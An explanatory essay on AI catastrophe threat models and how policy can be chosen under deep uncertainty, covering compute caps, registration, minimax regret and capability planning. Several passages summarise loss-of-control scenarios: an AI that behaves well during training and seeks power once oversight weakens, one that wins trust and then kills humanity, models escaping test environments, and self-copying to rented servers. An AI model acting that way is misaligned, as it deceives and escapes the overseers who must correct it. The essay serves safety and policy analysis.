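# Threat models in AI safety, and the case for and against detailed forecasts of catastrophe

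## What a threat model is and what the dispute is about

In AI safety, a *threat model* is an account of who or what could cause a particular harm, by which steps, and against which defences. Researchers write threat models for harms that range from fraud to human extinction, and AI companies base safety rules on them. People disagree about how much detail a threat model needs. Some who warn of an AI catastrophe argue that society can justify precautions without knowing how it would happen, or that a detailed account would be unreliable or dangerous to publish. Critics reply that people cannot choose, design or test a policy against a danger until someone has described it.

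### The warning of September 2026

The dispute reached a mass audience on the evening of September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.) He also wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that the first post had 169 million views five days later.

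Coxon wrote little about how the deaths would come about. He predicted "superhuman systems that can hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight" and acquire power and resources, MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported. On CNN he said the danger came from AI that improves itself, not from what current models can do, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Later in September he acknowledged that he needed to get better at explaining how extinction would happen, but found it "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) reported.

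Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, that is, for making it pursue the goals its developers intend. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Neither described how present systems could lead to those outcomes. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, which reported both replies, took the warnings seriously but called them vague and "impossible to validate or appraise".

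Other journalists were harsher. Emily Forlini, who covers AI for Fortune, complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026) that the public and regulators had nothing to act on. She wrote that Coxon's posts included no project that someone could shut down, no emails or screenshots, no cases in which executives ignored warning signs, no names of leaders who should step down, and no proposal for new legislation. She quoted the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting" and expected "terrible policy" to follow. Ian Krietzberg, an AI correspondent at Puck News, objected that Coxon had disclosed no non-public information about either company. Forlini still saw value in the posts, partly because Coxon had given up his Anthropic shares and partly because he had made it easier for other researchers to speak.

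Most of the items on Forlini's list are evidence of misconduct, which is not a threat model. A leaked email could prove that an executive ignored a warning without showing how anyone would die. Her complaint about policy goes too far, because Coxon did float a temporary ban on improving model capabilities, as both paddo and Geudens (2026), in *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'*, report. But his posts did not explain which steps toward catastrophe a ban would interrupt, or why it would be preferable to some other measure.

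### Threat model, pathway, scenario and forecast

People who argue about such warnings often use four terms interchangeably. *AI 2027*, a story the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, helps to tell them apart. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes and attacks the story's darker ending.

The threat model behind that ending is loss of control, in which AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, and those people can no longer correct or stop them. Here a superintelligent system causes the harm, and the defence that fails is its developers' ability to tell whether it shares their goals. A *pathway* is the chain of steps within a threat model that leads from present conditions to the harm. In this pathway, the system behaves well until its developers believe they have solved alignment. It then brings prosperity and wins trust, spreads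 its own industry over the planet, and finally removes the humans who are in its way.

A *scenario* is one concrete story of how events could unfold, which its author may offer as possible without thinking it likely. In *AI 2027*, for example, a system called Consensus-1 expands around human settlements for about three months, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Someone could reject all these details and still accept the pathway, because a system that had won the same trust might act in another year and by other means.

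A *forecast* is a statement of how likely an event is, often with a date. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has separately put the probability that AI wipes out humanity between one in five and one in three. That figure covers every route to extinction, so showing that Consensus-1 is far-fetched does not refute it. He and his co-writers also named 2027 as their modal year, the single most likely one, while their medians (the years by which they gave even odds) fell somewhat later. Pinker notes drily that 2027 is about six weeks away, as if that were the year of extinction. The passage he quotes puts the killing in 2030, but the mistake is easy to make when a scenario and a forecast share a title.

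Forecasts and scenarios can also appear separately. Hubinger's 10% is a forecast with no scenario. Among AI researchers, such a figure can be shorthand for "enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), whereas the public hears something closer to a measured failure rate for an aircraft. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) presents several stories in which all or almost all humans die, without assigning them probabilities, as possibilities that people can work to avoid.

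### From computer security to AI

The term "threat model" comes from computer security. An engineer protecting a system asks what is worth protecting (the assets), who might attack it (the adversary), what that attacker can do (the means), and what already stands in the way (the defences). For example, a hospital that stores patient records should tighten its login procedure if the likely adversary is a criminal gang that steals passwords. To protect the same records from a dishonest employee who already has a password, it should instead restrict and log what each employee can open, because a stricter login would not help. Checklists help engineers avoid missing a whole type of attack. Microsoft's STRIDE, which dates from 1999, covers six types, including false identities, tampering with data and denial of service.

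Some of this carries over to AI without change. In *misuse*, people deliberately use AI to cause harm, so there is a human adversary with a motive. Loss of control fits less well, because the adversary would be the product itself. Traditional threat assessment weighs an opponent's capability against its intent, and *from benchmark to threat model using capability trajectories* argues that this doesn't work for AI systems, because their intent is ambiguous and shifts with context. The essay therefore favours threat modelling that concentrates on capability. Evaluators can work with that rule, but it doesn't explain why a capable system would turn on people at all, which is the step that sceptics of loss of control most want to see argued.

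A formula from general risk analysis leads to a similar difficulty. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, responding to the September warnings, wrote risk as

R = H × E × V

where H is the probability of a hazard, E is the value of what is exposed to it, and V is the vulnerability of the exposed thing to that hazard. The exposure in an extinction warning is plain enough, since it takes in every human life. Benthall's objection concerns H. The warnings name "AI" as the hazard, and the word covers too many different things for anyone to attach a probability to it. In these terms a threat model describes the hazard and explains why existing defences leave people vulnerable to it.

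AI researchers have their own definition of a threat model for extinction-level risks. In *Threat Models (AI)*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, Quinn and Pfau define it as a story of how a particular risk plays out. They also give a stricter ideal from the researcher Rohin Shah, which combines a *development model* and a *risk model*. The development model explains how people come to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across most intellectual work. The risk model explains how AGI then leads to an existential catastrophe.

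A group at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind applied this division in 2022, in *Threat Model Literature Review*. One threat model it reviewed, by the analyst Ajeya Cotra, has both parts. In its development model, companies race ahead with only basic precautions, and one of them trains a single model, "Alex", with human feedback on a wide range of tasks. In its risk model, Alex becomes a skilled planner, realizes that it is a model in training, behaves well while humans are in control, and seeks power once their control weakens. The reviewers praised the clear assumptions and the detail about mechanisms, but thought some details unnecessary, such as the release of huge numbers of copies at once.

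The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI broke the argument into six claims, each conditional on the ones before it, and arrived at a 5% probability of catastrophe by 2070. The reviewers found the breakdown useful for locating disagreements, but wrote that the lack of a development model made concrete research questions hard to derive. They observed that a third model, by the researcher Richard Ngo, was easier to study by experiment because it focused on a specific deep learning system, but that this focus also made it easier for technical change to overtake. These judgments reflect the purpose of the review, which was to help choose alignment research projects. The lack of a development model would matter less to a legislator deciding whether to worry about the risk at all.

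### How specific an account can be

Accounts of AI catastrophe vary enormously in how much detail they give. One of the least detailed is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which many prominent researchers signed in 2023. It calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and gives no reasons. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes the statement and argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that superintelligent AI will very likely pursue goals, and very likely the wrong ones, and that building such a system would be lethal. It does not give a date or a sequence of events.

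Some accounts group the pathways to catastrophe into broad classes. Axios describes "doom" as a catch-all for several: people who turn AI into a weapon, systems that deceive their overseers and resist shutdown, and AI that improves AI faster than anyone can follow. Critch and Tsimerman sort catastrophes by intent. They call a catastrophe unintentional if nobody meant to kill, and otherwise classify it by whether the intention lay with a state, an institution, individuals or an AI system. Because these five classes cover every possible case, the scheme cannot show which ones deserve attention.

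The most detailed threat models are dated, step-by-step stories. For the unintentional class, Critch and Tsimerman imagine language models handling routine business correspondence by 2026 and humanoid robots becoming common from 2027. In their story, robots enter the workforce as legal persons in 2030. Machines then outbid people for land, solar panels replace crops, and most humans starve, although no one planned it. *AI 2027* is another such story.

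The two sides often have different parts of this range in mind. Coxon was speaking of the far end when he called it very difficult to convey specific scenarios. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, asks for something nearer the middle. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he wants an argument that leads from a superintelligent system with a motive to the annihilation of the whole species, and says he has never seen a sophisticated one. Such an argument would not need dates. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, advises readers to "always ask that person how", and asserts that "Doomers never have any specifics". The second claim is false as stated, because both *AI 2027* and the stories of Critch and Tsimerman had been public for more than a year. Hamiel's better point is that such accounts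 tend to skip real-world obstacles by assuming that a powerful enough AI will "figure it out".

Those who issue warnings thus face criticism whether or not they give details. Hamiel faults them for giving none, while Pinker takes the most detailed passage available and presents it as absurd. Some have another reason to stay general. The scientist Michael Nielsen, for example, has argued that publishing a truly convincing pathway could itself be dangerous.

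### What a threat model might be needed for

Whether anyone needs a threat model depends on the purpose, and the debate tends to run four purposes together.

One is to justify concern. The mathematician Timothy Gowers recently joined the advisory panel of an AI safety institute that Tsimerman founded, though he does not share Tsimerman's level of alarm. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) reasons that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million, which is 0.1% of the world's population. This calculation doesn't specify how extinction would happen. But it assumes that mathematicians could achieve the 0.1% reduction, and anyone who wants to show that a particular project would do so has to explain what the project would prevent.

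That explanation matters for a different task, choosing a measure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Yet Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on capability improvements, while Amodei proposed a slower pace that, in his words, "does not mean halting model training", as paddo points out. Their shared concern did not determine which measure to take. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) shows why the pathway matters to this choice. It distinguishes restrictions on training a model from restrictions on running it and on modifying it after the main training. If dangerous systems already exist, limits on new training do little, and governments have to control how people use the existing ones.

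Someone must then set the details. A limit on training needs a number, and choosing it means taking a view of where danger begins, even if only that a wide margin is prudent. Finally, someone must judge whether the measure worked, which is easier for recent incidents than for extinction. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic models broke out of test environments and entered real computer systems. The security experts in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) take the incidents on record as grounds for tighter oversight, not for panic. A company can repair a test environment and check whether the next model gets out. Nobody can run that check on extinction, so an evaluator has to look for earlier steps towards it, and needs at least a rough pathway to know which steps those are.

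Three proposals depend on a pathway in different ways. A cap on training data would limit how much data a developer may use for one model. Because it would restrain ability in general, it may be a *general measure*, one that helps about equally whichever pathway turns out to be real. Registration of training runs would require developers to notify an authority before they start training a large model. It stops nothing by itself, but it lets the authority know who is building what. Separation of AI from nuclear command would keep AI systems out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. This is a *targeted measure*, which helps only against certain pathways, and the case for it starts from a fairly specific account of the danger. According to ABC News, RAND researchers concluded in 2025 that strict safeguards in command and control currently prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons,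 but that this could change if AI models enter the decision chain or gain unauthorized access to the systems.

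## When a safety measure depends on a forecast

For any proposed measure, one can work out how much the case for it depends on a particular pathway. Suppose that a catastrophe would cause a loss L and could come about by several pathways. Each pathway has a probability p, and the measure would remove some fraction r of the risk on that pathway. If the measure costs C, in the same units as the loss, it is worth its cost when

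L × (p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ) > C

where the subscripts number the pathways. (Adding the terms assumes that at most one pathway leads to catastrophe. When the probabilities are small, the error from overlap is negligible.)

Now suppose the measure removes the same fraction r on every pathway. Then r comes outside the bracket, the terms left inside add up to the total probability of catastrophe, P, and the condition becomes

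L × r × P > C

The calculation no longer depends on the split between pathways, so someone who fears misuse and someone who fears loss of control can agree to adopt the measure, provided they agree on P and r.

If r is high on some pathways and low on others, whether a measure is worth adopting can depend on how the risk is split among them. The split doesn't matter if the measure would be worth adopting even with all the risk on the pathway where it works worst, or not worth adopting even with all the risk on the pathway where it works best. A forecast of the split matters only for measures between these two cases.

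A smoke alarm is close to a general measure in this sense. Its buyer needs to know that houses sometimes burn and that nearly every kind of fire makes smoke, but not whether a fire will start in the kitchen or in the wiring. General measures against AI catastrophe have the same two requirements. Someone who puts the total probability at 0.002% expects a thousandth of the benefit that someone at 2% expects, and may reasonably reject the measure, even though both agree that it doesn't matter how the probability is split among pathways. Whoever proposes the measure must also give a reason to think that r is above zero on every pathway, which means finding something the pathways have in common. A cap on training data, for example, is general only if the danger on each pathway grows with the abilities that a model gains from data. That is still a claim about pathways, although a much weaker one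 than a scenario.

### Two measures and an unknown split

Suppose the total risk is 2%, divided in unknown shares between pathway A and pathway B, and a government can afford only one of two equally expensive measures. Measure X removes 10% of the risk on each pathway, so it lowers the total by 0.2 percentage points whatever the split. Measure Y removes 40% of the risk on pathway A and does nothing about B. If A makes up half the risk, Y lowers the total by 0.4 points, twice as much as X. If A makes up a tenth, Y lowers it by only 0.08 points. The two measures are equally good when A makes up 25% of the risk, because 40% of 25% is 10%.

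The government therefore only needs to know whether A's share is above or below 25%. If supporters of Y can show that A accounts for between 30% and 90% of the risk, they have made their case against X. Narrowing that range to exactly 50% wouldn't change the decision.

A forecast has value when it could change the choice. Suppose A's share is either zero or 50%, with equal probability. Y then removes either nothing or 0.4 points, which averages 0.2, the same as X. If the government learns the share before it chooses, it chooses X when the share is zero and Y when it is 50%, and removes 0.3 points on average. Knowing the share therefore removes an extra 0.1 points of risk on average. If the catastrophe is extinction, that is the same reduction that Gowers valued at more than eight million lives.

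Real forecasts can be wrong. If the forecaster identifies the right share three times in four, the average benefit is 0.25 points, so the forecast adds half as much as a perfect one would. A forecaster who is right only half the time adds nothing. Waiting for a forecast is also risky if the catastrophe could happen in the meantime. Even if the forecast will be perfect, waiting beats acting at once only if less than a third of the total risk falls within the waiting period, because losing a third of the 0.3-point benefit reduces it to 0.2, the same as acting at once.

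### Adversaries who change pathway

The example so far assumes that the two pathways are independent, as accidents would be, but a human adversary who finds one pathway blocked can try the other. If half of the harm Y prevents on pathway A moves to pathway B, Y's benefit halves, and A must account for 50% of the risk, rather than 25%, for Y to match X. If three quarters of the harm moves, Y can at best match X, even if all the risk starts on A. X loses less to switching because it reduces the risk on both pathways by the same proportion, which gives an adversary little reason to switch.

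Adversaries who adapt to defences undermine the event tree, a standard tool of risk analysis. An event tree is a diagram that branches at each uncertain event and gives every branch a probability. The US Department of Homeland Security used event trees in its 2006 assessment of bioterrorism. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* judged that event trees alone are insufficient for modelling terrorism, because it involves intelligent adversaries. Engineers can assign a fixed probability to a valve sticking, but a terrorist can look for the branch with the weakest defences, so a new defence on one branch changes the probabilities on the others.

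The best-known evidence on switching comes from airports. In 1978, the researcher William Landes found that there were far fewer hijackings in the three years after American airports installed metal detectors in 1973. The economist Walter Enders later found that other complex attacks, such as kidnappings and hostage takings, had replaced the missing hijackings one for one. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, the detectors did not change the number of terrorist incidents. On that count the net r was about zero, but a count of incidents is a crude measure of harm, since a hijacked airliner can put many more people at risk than a kidnapping does.

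Later work leaves the size of the effect uncertain. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's collection of evidence reviews, describes a meta-analysis in which tighter airport security was associated with about 6.8 more non-hijacking events per unit of time. Four of its five studies used data only from 1968 to 1988. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, compared trends before and after the detectors arrived for terrorist groups that had already attacked aviation. Some attacks shifted to other methods or targets, but in other cases the detectors also reduced attacks that they did not directly prevent. Hsu and Apel note that research on ordinary crime has long found that displacement is far from inevitable.

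How much to discount a targeted AI safety measure therefore depends on the threat model. If one company's model refuses to help someone commit a crime, that person may turn to another company's model, so the discount could be large. The same worry applies to loss of control, because a system pursuing a goal might look for a way around an obstacle. A repair for an ordinary malfunction keeps its full value, because nothing is trying to get around it.

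### Deciding without agreed probabilities

The probabilities above are invented, but some industries set real limits. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite these limits and think similar ones would, in theory, be the ideal test for AI. In practice, they think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to base decisions on. They advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which extra safeguards apply, and to use risk estimates as one input when setting them.

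The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and reject the calculation altogether for AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a sound probability needs either a class of similar past events, as car insurers have, or a precise model, as poker players have. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither, and their personal estimates can differ by orders of magnitude. It may even be unclear whether a policy would raise or lower the risk.

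Planners in other fields call this deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) defines it as a situation in which the people involved "do not know or agree on the relationships among actions, consequences, and probabilities". Planners have developed several ways to proceed in such situations, three of which could apply to measures against AI catastrophe.

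#### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, developed robust decision making, which planners have used for water supply, energy and coastal protection. Analysts start with candidate strategies instead of a prediction. They use computers to test each strategy against a very large number of plausible futures and look for the conditions under which it fails (Lempert 2019, *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*). Decision makers then weigh those weaknesses or change the strategy.

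To apply the method to X and Y, the government first sets a standard of success, such as a reduction of at least 0.15 points. X then succeeds under every split, while Y fails whenever A's share is below about 19%. This shows the government which disagreement about pathways is worth resolving, without estimating A's share. The results depend heavily on the standard, however. If the government requires 0.25 points, X fails under every split, and Y succeeds whenever A's share is above about 31%.

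Lempert's approach is usually paired with robust satisficing, a norm that favors a strategy that does well enough across many futures over one that is best in the most likely future. In *Tough enough*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) assess this norm as philosophers and compare several ways of formulating it. Choosing a formulation, like choosing a standard, leaves room for judgment even when no probabilities are used.

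Written scenarios can provide a small version of the same test. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, describes five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor dominates. In one ending of the slow-progress scenario, cheap open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, spread widely and do little damage. In the other, a group removes the safeguards from a capable open-weight model in December 2027, and automated hacking overwhelms small companies and municipal governments. A ban on such models would have prevented much of the harm in the second ending but given up real benefits in the first. Better computer security for small organizations would have helped in both, because cybercrime rises in both.

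#### Minimax regret

Another method is to limit *regret*, the difference between a policy's result in a given future and the result of the best policy for that future. Under the minimax regret criterion, the planner finds each policy's largest regret across all the futures considered and chooses the policy for which that figure is smallest. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies this criterion to climate policies across rival model structures. The robust choice involves faster cuts in emissions, so planning for robustness can mean doing more.

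The results for X and Y, in percentage points of risk, are as follows.

| A's share of the risk | X removes | Y removes | Regret of choosing X | Regret of choosing Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 25% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

If every split is possible, X has a maximum regret of 0.6 points and Y only 0.2, so a planner who follows the criterion buys Y, the targeted measure, even though X's benefit doesn't vary. A planner who wanted the best guaranteed result would instead buy X, because it always removes 0.2 points and Y might remove none. If analysts agree that A's share cannot exceed 40%, X's maximum regret falls to 0.12 points, and the criterion favors X instead. No one has assigned a probability to any split, but the decision depends on which splits count as possible, so whoever lists them has a large influence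 on it.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues for halting progress toward superintelligence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines the decision to sign a treaty that would do this. If governments wrongly carry on, humanity dies out, whereas wrongly halting risks losing economic, military, scientific and medical benefits and falling behind countries that ignore the treaty. A planner who counts extinction as by far the greater loss and applies minimax regret to these two errors will sign, however improbable extinction is. The argument then depends entirely on whether extinction belongs on the list of possible futures, and a one-in-a-billion danger would be treated the same as a one-in-ten danger.

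#### Capability-based planning

A government can also plan for what it would need to be able to do in many different crises, without forecasting which crisis is most likely. Defence and homeland security planners call this capability-based planning. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, and give Britain's experience with COVID-19 as a reason for doing so. Pandemic influenza topped the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the government had not prepared for a disease that people could spread without symptoms. The official risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with a likelihood below one in 100,000 a year, so it could leave out a novel danger from AI.

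The team assembled 28 scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyber threats. Within each class, they selected for variety rather than likelihood, using three yes-or-no questions, including whether someone intends the outcome and whether an AI system acts without human approval. They did this to avoid a bias they saw in American planning, where 12 of 15 national scenarios were about terrorism. When several scenarios fit the same combination of answers, they chose the most severe.

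They then listed 65 capabilities a government might need, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a deployed AI system. For each scenario, a rater judges whether the capability would meet a need, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. The rater also scores its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. The rater doesn't have to estimate how likely the scenario is. Imagining an unreleased model that copies itself to rented computers is enough to raise the questions of who would notice, which agency would take charge and what legal power that agency would have to shut the machines down.

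The pilot covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and each received at most two ratings. In nearly all cases, the raters thought a government would have to prepare in advance. Existing institutions could absorb part of a biological or cyber crisis but would help less with loss of control or concentration of power. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so a government lacking any one of them would fail.

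The team also ranked the capabilities under five decision rules a government might adopt. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of them. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if a full study confirms this, governments could start preparing before they agree on probabilities or on how much risk to accept. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities that could decisively change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, mobilizing institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, and containing deployed systems in 32%.

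The agreement among the other four rules is weaker evidence than it looks, because all four set the same minimum for effectiveness. The one rule with a stricter minimum produced a different order. Counting scenarios also gives each one the same weight, however likely it is. The team concedes that this is not neutral, because the choice of scenarios becomes an implicit weighting. Their method doesn't need forecasts, but it does need threat models, in the form of 28 scenarios detailed enough for a rater to say what would help. A government that knew only that AI might somehow kill everyone could not use it.

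### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor reject probability estimates and instead recommend policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them prove false. They therefore favour *resilience*, by which they mean acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it comes. They oppose most *nonproliferation*, meaning attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning open-weight models.

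They object to nonproliferation partly because they think it would fail, since the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. But they also think it could increase some risks. If only a few companies may build advanced models, many products will depend on the same model, and a single flaw will expose them all, much as computer worms exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. In the decision rule, r can therefore be negative. Suppose a measure removes 40% of the risk on pathway A but adds 20% to the risk on pathway B. It lowers the total risk only if A's share is above one third, and raises it if A's share is below that. A forecast of how the risk is split matters more for a measure like this than for one that has no effect on pathway B.

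They call three groups of resilience policies "no regret". The first protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press. The second builds capacity through research funding, transparency rules and technical expertise in government. The third includes early warning systems, the reporting of harmful incidents and legal protection for whistleblowers. Many people who disagree about superintelligence could accept these policies. But to call a policy "no regret" is to claim only that r is not negative on any pathway, and r could still be small on the pathway that worries Coxon. A society can recover from a cyberattack on its hospitals but not from extinction, so resilience policies have value against extinction only if they help prevent or interrupt the harm.

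Narayanan and Kapoor's remaining group of measures includes open model releases and more competition among developers. They acknowledge that these would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They still advise governments to pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course. This advice relies on a judgment about the relative likelihood of the pathways, though they give no number.

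*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* restated the case in May 2026. Nuclear nonproliferation took an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It could work because bomb makers need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. The paper argues that AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, and estimates that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. Defences further along the pathway would work wherever the danger came from. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders whether the customer took advice from an AI model or a textbook.

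This is a strong argument against relying on restriction alone, but a weaker one against using restriction to gain time, which Kapoor and Narayanan accept may help in the short run. They also admit that resilience needs laws, money and cooperation from many bodies, and that the US government has been bad at supplying them. If a resilience programme would remove 10% of the risk but has a 50% chance of being carried out, a planner using the decision rule should count it as removing 5%.

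### The precautionary principle

Some advocates of caution appeal to the precautionary principle, which has been part of environmental law for decades and has weaker and stronger forms. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A group of scientists, officials and activists who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 proposed a stronger form, which calls for precaution even if some cause-and-effect relationships are not established scientifically and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity.

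The Rio wording fits the decision rule easily. It calls for governments to act on a probability short of certainty, but the measures must be cost-effective, so governments still have to weigh L, p, r and C. The Wingspread wording comes closer to justifying action without a pathway, since it lets regulators act before anyone has established how the harm would happen.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argues against the strong form of the principle. He grants that a low risk can justify regulation, as it justifies buying smoke alarms and insurance, but points out that precautions create risks too. A ban on a drug may spare patients its side effects and leave others to die of the disease. A regulator who must avoid every step that might cause harm can neither ban the drug nor permit it, so the principle gives no direction. Sunstein thinks it seems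 to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others, especially the loss of benefits and the side effects of regulation.

The objection applies to AI. A long halt could delay medical treatments, and some patients who need them would die. A rule requiring proof of harmlessness would stop a regulator from imposing a halt, as well as a company from releasing its next model.

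Sunstein proposes a narrower alternative, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, which concerns worst cases whose probability nobody can state. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that this principle would justify regulating AI without conclusive evidence of an existential threat. The principle avoids the paralysis if the outcomes on one side are much worse than those on the other. Delayed treatments are a grave loss, but people could resume the work after a halt, whereas nobody could undo extinction.

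The inequality holds only if the precaution does not itself lead toward catastrophe. Suppose the careful developers obey a halt and a reckless one does not. The reckless developer might then be the first to build a superintelligence, so extinction could result from either halting or carrying on. The severity of extinction would no longer be a reason to choose one over the other. A government would have to judge whether the developers who would stop are more dangerous than those who would not, which requires at least a rough forecast of how each group might cause a catastrophe.

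## Caps on training and registration of training runs

The case for capping the size of training runs, or for requiring developers to register them with an authority, rests on the observation that AI systems are growing more capable and the belief that some of the added capability could be dangerous. It doesn't depend on an account of how a catastrophe would happen. A cap limits capability, but it also prevents whatever good the more capable systems would have done. Registration has much smaller drawbacks, but its value depends on what the authority does with the information.

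### How a cap limits ability

Developers estimate the compute that a training run needs with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (the words and word fragments it trains on). The 6 is there because, for every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to correct the model. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

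A developer under a compute cap can divide the allowed compute between a bigger model and more training data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that training on roughly 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a given amount of compute. At that ratio, a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP allows a model of about 900 billion parameters trained on about 18 trillion tokens.

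A cap on data leaves the developer free to enlarge the model, but with shrinking returns. Hoffmann's team fitted a formula for the *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token:

loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

If D cannot exceed one trillion tokens, the last term never falls below 0.18, so the loss stays above 1.87 however large the model is. With ten trillion tokens, the minimum loss drops to 1.78. Other researchers have since revised the constants, but a limit on data still sets a minimum loss.

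The formula does not refer to hacking, biology or any other danger. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that lower loss has accompanied progress in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. A cap can therefore serve as a general measure, but for the same reason it holds back a model's help with drug design as much as its help with hacking.

### Choosing the number

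The formula does not determine where a government should put the cap. To base the cap on a danger, officials would have to know the loss at which a dangerous ability appears. OpenAI published the scores of its successive models in November 2026, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's response that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

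A government that doesn't know what level of training would be dangerous could freeze training at its present level. This assumes that today's models are tolerable and the next ones may not be. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, examine such a freeze, lasting at least a few months. They don't think the government needs to know the danger point, because they consider alignment and control, security, and society's readiness for self-improving AI already inadequate, and each of these concerns is a partial threat model.

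Another option is to set the cap well below the level thought to be dangerous. A draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2025 would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of what outside estimates give for GPT-4, which was released in 2023. Someone who thinks superintelligence would be lethal and expects algorithms to keep improving has reason to set the cap that low, but someone who mainly fears a gradual rise in fraud does not.

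The compute threshold for reporting a model can vary greatly with the threat being considered. A 2023 American executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but set the threshold at 10²³, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The difference evidently reflects a belief that models specializing in biology become dangerous with much less compute.

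### Better algorithms and better data

A fixed cap on compute weakens as researchers learn to reach the same capability with less compute, a trend the research organization Epoch AI calls software efficiency. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a training run at the cap would, after two years, match one that originally needed eight times as much compute, so a regulator who wanted to keep capability constant would have to divide the cap by eight.

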